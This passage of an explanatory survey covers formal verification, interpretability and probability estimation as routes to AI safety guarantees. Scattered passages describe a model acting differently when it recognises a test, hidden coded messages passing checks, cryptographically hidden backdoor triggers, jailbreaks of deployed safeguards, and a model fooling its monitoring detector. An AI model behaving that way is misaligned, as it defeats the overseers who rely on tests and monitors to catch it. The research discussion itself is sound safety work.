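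They began by testing whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. For each of 200 test sentences, they chose a word with many meanings and produced variants of the text before it. They recorded the model's activations at that word for every variant and found the smallest box containing them all. Then they searched the box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features.

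The table gives the overlap between the original 20 features and those at the worst point found, averaged over the model's layers. An overlap of 1 means all 20 stayed the same. If 10 stayed, the overlap would be 10/30, or 0.33, because the two lists would contain 30 different features in total.

| Model | Parameters | Replacement network | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
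| GPT-2 | 124 million | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.8 billion | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6 billion | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
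| Gemma 2 | 2.6 billion | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-2, the smallest model, has both the most and the least stable features when one word changes.

As with the safeNLP boxes, the worst point may not correspond to any real sentence, so the attack may exaggerate the problem. In the paper's main example, four of the top eight features activated by a request about how someone could culture a sample are biological. The permitted change is to replace "someone" with "somebody", and at the worst point all four drop out of the top eight. But the researchers found that point by searching the box, so the example doesn't show that the reworded sentence would have this effect.

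Boxes are less of a problem for proofs, because a limit that holds everywhere in the box also holds for every variant used to build it. For a transcoder, Ladner and Althoff try to prove that

|output of the block − output of the transcoder| ≤ δ

for every number in the output and every point in the box. For an autoencoder, the same inequality compares the residual stream with its reconstruction. They join the two sides into a single difference network, much as Hadad and colleagues paired a network with its circuit, and pass it to the verifier CORA. If the proof succeeds, they try a smaller δ, and if it fails, a larger one. The attack supplies a figure that the gap can reach, so the true maximum lies between the two.

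GPT-2's replacement networks have 24,576 features, while its residual stream has only 768 numbers. Tracking a set of possible values through all the features would take a lot of memory. But a replacement network has only one nonlinear layer, so the researchers can replace each feature with a linear approximation and an error range, then multiply the weight tables on either side into one 768-by-768 table. This reduces the computation by a factor of about 32, and a typical sentence took 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

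The researchers proved that at GPT-2's layer 1, the autoencoder's error stays below 1 for a typical sentence, a limit about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the residual stream. In later layers, both the proved limits and the errors found by the attack rose, so loose bounds from the verifier can't fully explain the increase. The researchers judge that the autoencoders at later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully.

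The same approach worked on the other four models, one layer at a time, and the gap widened with depth in each. For the Llama autoencoder, which has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest, the typical maximum error at layer 1 was between 0.06 and 0.23 when one word changed, and between 0.19 and 1.94 when the whole sentence changed. When the whole sentence changed, the verifier could not determine whether a feature would be among the 32 for nearly all features.

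Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 to make the proofs easier. The training penalised the size of the set of possible errors as well as the error on ordinary sentences. This reduced the typical proved limit by about 90%. The number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, which should make the result easier to interpret. Reconstruction of the original sentences got slightly worse.

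The tighter limit was still loose, at about 50 for a typical sentence and above 800 for a quarter of sentences, even though the box typically extended less than 1 from its centre in any direction. The benefit also depended on the size of the box. In a separate test with boxes extending only 0.01 in each direction, the retrained autoencoder had a typical limit of 30, compared with 11 for the original.

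The researchers also calculated how many of the top 20 features are certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. They found the range of possible values for each feature, and counted a feature as safe if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. For example, suppose we want the top 2 of three features, with ranges of 5 to 7, 3 to 6 and 2 to 4. The first feature's lowest value is 5, which only the second could reach, so the first is safe. Both of the others could reach the second feature's lowest value of 3, so the second isn't safe.

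Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 features were provably safe. The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that a feature can be at its lowest while all competing features are at their highest. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the variants with a single synonym. If the model's own computation changes, a faithful replacement should change too.

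### Why the proofs stop at single layers

These results assume that the activations at each layer stay inside the box drawn from the sampled variants. Proving this would require following the whole set of permitted inputs through all the earlier layers. Verifiers can do that in principle, but their bounds become too loose after several layers of attention and neurons, and a whole language model may be too large for a single calculation.

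Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each layer separately and then linking the proofs. Two proofs can be linked only if every output the first layer could produce falls inside the box of inputs that the next layer's proof covers. If the proved outputs range from −5 to 5 and the next box covers only −1 to 1, the proofs can't be linked. Enlarging the second box would widen the range of its layer's outputs, which might then no longer fit the third box. At GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are currently about five times too small.

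They suggest using more computation to tighten the bounds, or retraining parts of the language model as well as the replacement network. Retraining would limit the guarantee to the retrained model, as with Gross's similar proposal for compact proofs. Even a complete chain would leave a gap, because a faithful replacement network can still lack a feature for something that matters, and nobody reading the features would see it.

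Guarantees are harder to carry over from small networks to large ones than findings or methods are. Attribution graphs that explain only a quarter of prompts are still useful for those prompts, but a proof about the whole model doesn't hold if any step is missing.

### Whether to study small models first

Researchers can use small models to find out what their tools miss. In the Aunt Sally example, they already knew how two-layer transformers solve the task, so they could see that the attribution graph had left out the important step. If they had been studying a large model without knowing how it solves the task, the same graph might have looked complete.

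Simple tasks help for a similar reason. Ameisen and colleagues could check each addition feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The checks revealed many mistakes in the labels they had given the features after reading examples of text, such as labeling the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the answer ends in 5". They expect such errors to be worse for features connected with refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

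There is also a precedent in physics, where researchers learned a great deal from systems simple enough to solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that solvable networks can give the same kind of insight. One example is a deep network without nonlinear steps, whose training they can describe mathematically. They also point to regularities that appear across many different networks.

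But their argument supports only some kinds of work on small networks. They want to predict averages and other broad statistics rather than explain every weight, and they expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If so, a tiny network could be harder to explain than a large one because it is an exception to the general rules. ARC's estimates for random networks fit this, since they improved as the networks became wider. A researcher who spent years on the 432-parameter network might end up explaining peculiarities that larger networks don't share.

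In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where partial understanding is enough. The team includes Neel Nanda, first author on the modular addition study. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

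The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Replacement networks still had large errors, with no sign of improvement. When researchers disable a component, other parts of the model can compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do, which makes these experiments hard to interpret. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so explaining how they choose one token explains only a small part of their behavior.

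The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without knowing how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

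DeepMind's team now prefers to judge research by whether it helps with a measurable task, such as finding a goal that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. The team spent much of 2024 making autoencoders more accurate without knowing how much accuracy would be enough. It learned more by trying them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

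Such tasks can also mislead, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could do very well on a test but miss every subtler deception. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that people who make the most important discoveries can rarely say in advance how those discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The history of science has many examples of both, so it doesn't settle how this field should divide its effort.

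The word "dead" overstates the disagreement. The team doesn't rule out complete reverse engineering succeeding with more time, and regards it as one bet among several. Barez and colleagues likewise list both the pragmatic and the ambitious approaches among six directions for the field. The practical question is whether an additional researcher should try to explain a small network completely or work on a specific problem in a current model.

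Whether results carry over depends largely on what the researcher wants to claim. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment needed only a change that worked, and a complete account of a smaller model would probably not have helped. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious interpretability might one day provide guarantees, such as that a model honestly reports its beliefs, and that pragmatic interpretability has no obvious equivalent. This is the strongest reason to continue with small networks, where people can already prove some properties. But it is a reason to look for methods that will still work on larger models, and the work on GPT-2 suggests that this may require training those models differently.

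## Whether such guarantees could support claims about AI safety

A proof about a large AI system would matter most if it showed that the system is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because no system, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

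Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A computer checks the proof before it runs the software. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but one program that checks proofs has only about 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro don't propose verifying large language models themselves, because they consider the models' inner workings far too messy. They would also require proofs for hardware, so that chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a proof of safety.

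They defend the word "only" by arguing that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a hostile AI might find it. This is correct, but the proof might have to go through every case. Nobody could write or check such a proof for GPT-2 small, which has 10^4,814 full-length inputs, so a system can be safe without having a proof that anyone could use.

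### Checking each action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

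Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a reservoir that overflows at 10 metres. The world model is

next level = level + inflow − release

where the inflow is between 0 and 2 metres an hour and the AI can release up to 3. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. If the level is now 9, the verifier accepts any release of at least 1 metre, because 9 + 2 − 1 = 10.

The AI that proposes the release could have trillions of parameters, since the verifier checks only the number it proposes. If a verifier can check every action this way, the network's size no longer matters. The difficulty is then in the world model and the specification, which most of the proofs about neural networks described so far did not need. Those proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs, but proving anything about the consequences of those outputs requires a world model.

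### Replacing the network with a program

Another way to avoid verifying a large network is to replace it with ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are valuable because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code could run it just as efficiently. An AI might write the code itself, or interpretability tools might extract the algorithm from the weights.

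The evidence for extraction comes from very small networks. MIPS recovered a program for adding binary numbers but failed to do so for base 3. A language model may have no short program to extract if much of its ability comes from a vast number of separate facts and rules of thumb.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a readable version of an AI's strategy could be harder to produce than a readable world model. They note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A short program can check that every move is legal without an explanation of how the player chose it.

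New software is a more promising target, particularly if the specification already exists. One proposed example is translating a program from C into Rust. The old program largely serves as the specification, because the new one must do the same thing. The new program must also lack certain kinds of security hole. People have already proved the correctness of the seL4 operating-system kernel, although this took enormous effort. Such proofs could make it much harder for an AI to break into a computer, but they would not restrict what it does with access that someone has given it.

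### Harm has no precise specification

The reservoir is easy to specify because the danger can be expressed as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons, but nobody has precisely defined these behaviors.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the difficulty of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then someone would have to extract its beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

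A measurable substitute can fail when an AI pursues it. In the reservoir example, an AI that always releases as much water as it can will satisfy the specification, but it will leave the town without water and may flood the valley below.

Local robustness is much further from "does no harm", because a correct answer may help someone do damage even if no small change to the input can alter it.

### What the proof assumes about the world

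Andrew Dickson objects that any guarantee will apply only to a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. They did not even rule out the computer stopping because of a defective transistor.

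If a storm added 4 metres to the reservoir in an hour and 1 metre was released, the level would rise from 9 metres to 12. The proof would still be valid, because it applies only to inflows of at most 2 metres.

Dickson concludes that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, let alone proofs against an AI escaping human control. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

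Ammann, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model can be reliable without being exact. "The inflow is between 0 and 2 metres" may be true even if nobody can predict the rain. A model that allows for everything that could happen gives conservative but correct guarantees, much as bound propagation does inside a network.

Ammann applies this to viruses. A verifier could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. This is a good answer to the claim that only a complete simulation would do, but showing that a virus can't infect people is narrower than showing that it is harmless. A virus that destroys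 crops could pass the test and still cause a famine.

The proposals also include monitors that detect when the world departs from the model. A rain gauge could trigger a simple backup controller that opens the outlet fully. The verifier then only has to prove that the AI's next action leaves the reservoir in a state from which the backup can recover, which is easier than proving that the AI will always behave well. The backup still has to act in time, and no backup could recover from some harmful actions, such as releasing a virus.

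Short time horizons help as well. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000 per hour, this is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. The reservoir might well survive the year, but the proof would give almost no assurance that it will.

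A hostile AI might also hide something in an answer that passes every check, such as a coded message to another system. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or none, so it could convey at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have exactly one solution, but a looser requirement would limit how many acceptable answers the AI can choose from.

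Some of the disagreement is about how much the proponents promise. Dickson criticises them for expecting failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe responds that the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Ammann says the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It suits areas that people understand well scientifically, such as power grids and supply chains.

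This narrower version of the proposal is more credible, but it falls far short of proving that an AI never lies. It is a much better fit for the small aircraft and drone controllers that verifiers can already handle than for chatbots and general-purpose agents, which are among the systems people most want guarantees for.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs by hand was a strong objection to relying on such guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hardest and predicted that AI would soon transform theorem proving.

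They were right about theorem proving. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

In October the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of the proof language Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that Lean checked every logical step and that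 the work exposed a problem in one published argument.

The human effort required should therefore no longer prevent people from verifying much more software than seL4. AI agents could also take over work that researchers have done by hand on small networks. For the four-token transformers, for example, agents could try thousands of proof strategies and keep the ones that give the best bounds.

However, using AI to write proofs may not make proofs about large networks any shorter. If, as Gross and colleagues suspect, there is no short explanation for why the random errors in a network cancel, an AI can't find one. Verification also remains hard in the worst case, because writing proofs faster doesn't reduce the number of possibilities to check.

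Some properties that people want to prove are also false. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If some prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, no proof can show that it never does. AI agents might usefully find the prompt sooner, but developers would have to change the model before anyone could prove the property.

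Both mathematical projects also began with an exact statement and a human proof, and AI safety has neither. The lack of a human proof may matter less as AI gets better at finding proofs, but the lack of an exact statement is a more serious problem. People can trust the classification without reading its 43.1 million lines of Lean, but someone has to read the theorem and its definitions, because Lean can't detect a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For an AI that acts in the world, the statement includes the whole world model and the definition of harm.

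Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much more than with these earlier stages, and thinks an AI able to supply good enough models would arrive too late. Ammann expects useful help sooner, from assistants that suggest parts of a model and point out surprising consequences, as coding assistants already do for programs. But Ammann doesn't want to automate modeling fully, since a mistaken or misaligned AI could build its errors into the model. People would still have to check the world model, so it could be no larger than they can read and understand.

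### Estimating rare failures

A safety argument can show that failures are rare enough to accept, without ruling them out entirely. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Society could set a similar limit for AI and require developers to show that they meet it.

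Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity to estimate as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here D is the distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C returns 1 if an output counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary testing can't measure this probability if it is very small. If a million runs produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. A service that answers a billion questions a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily.

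Rare failures can also become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to forge documents that convince the model. ARC hopes instead to use the model's internal structure. Testers could randomise details they can't predict, such as the name of the president, and a few combinations might convince the model. An algorithm might then detect that three neurons each check one detail and that the model behaves harmfully if all three are active. It could estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour without finding a document that triggers it.

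So far, the methods work only on much simpler problems. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters, and defined a failure as the model outputting a particular rare token. They tested how well each method could estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they normally occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears, and the word normally appears in one input in a million. A tester could include the word in half of the inputs and count each failure as 0.000002. The average would then be 0.5 × 0.000002, or one in a million, which is the true failure rate. A method that used the model's final activations did better than ordinary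 sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no failures for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. They work with the activations instead and approach the failure in stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion, but a program can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of samples.

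With roughly equal penalties for estimates that are too high and too low, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for low estimates, the earlier activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better kind of mistake in a safety audit. Neither method proves an upper limit, since both depend on simplifying assumptions about how the activations vary.

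The table compares what different kinds of evidence could contribute to a safety argument, with invented figures:

| Evidence | Possible claim | How the conclusion could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | no failures in a million runs | the failures are too rare to appear |
| Estimated probability | about one failure in a trillion runs | the method has missed a cause of failure |
| Proved limit on the probability | at most one failure in a trillion runs | the inputs in use differ from those assumed |
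| Proof for every permitted input | no failures | the specification or world model is wrong |

A wrong specification would undermine all four. The probabilities also assume that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain 12-digit code, a random code has a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering it, but an attacker who knows the code will succeed every time. Only a proof covering every input can rule this out. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could use cryptography to hide such a trigger so that nobody without the code could realistically find it.

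Probabilities are easier to combine into an argument about a whole system. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, about one attack in a million will get past both. But safeguards trained on the same data may well miss the same attacks, so anyone making this argument has to justify assuming independence.

An estimate also doesn't require a written definition of harm, because the detector C can be another AI that judges the outputs. ARC suggests building this detector from several models that investigate whether an output is suspicious, then training the main model to minimize the estimated probability of catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, in which case a very low estimate would mean only that the detector rarely flags the model's outputs.

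ARC's ideas for dealing with this also depend on explaining how trained networks work. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also wants to automate ARC's research as quickly as possible.
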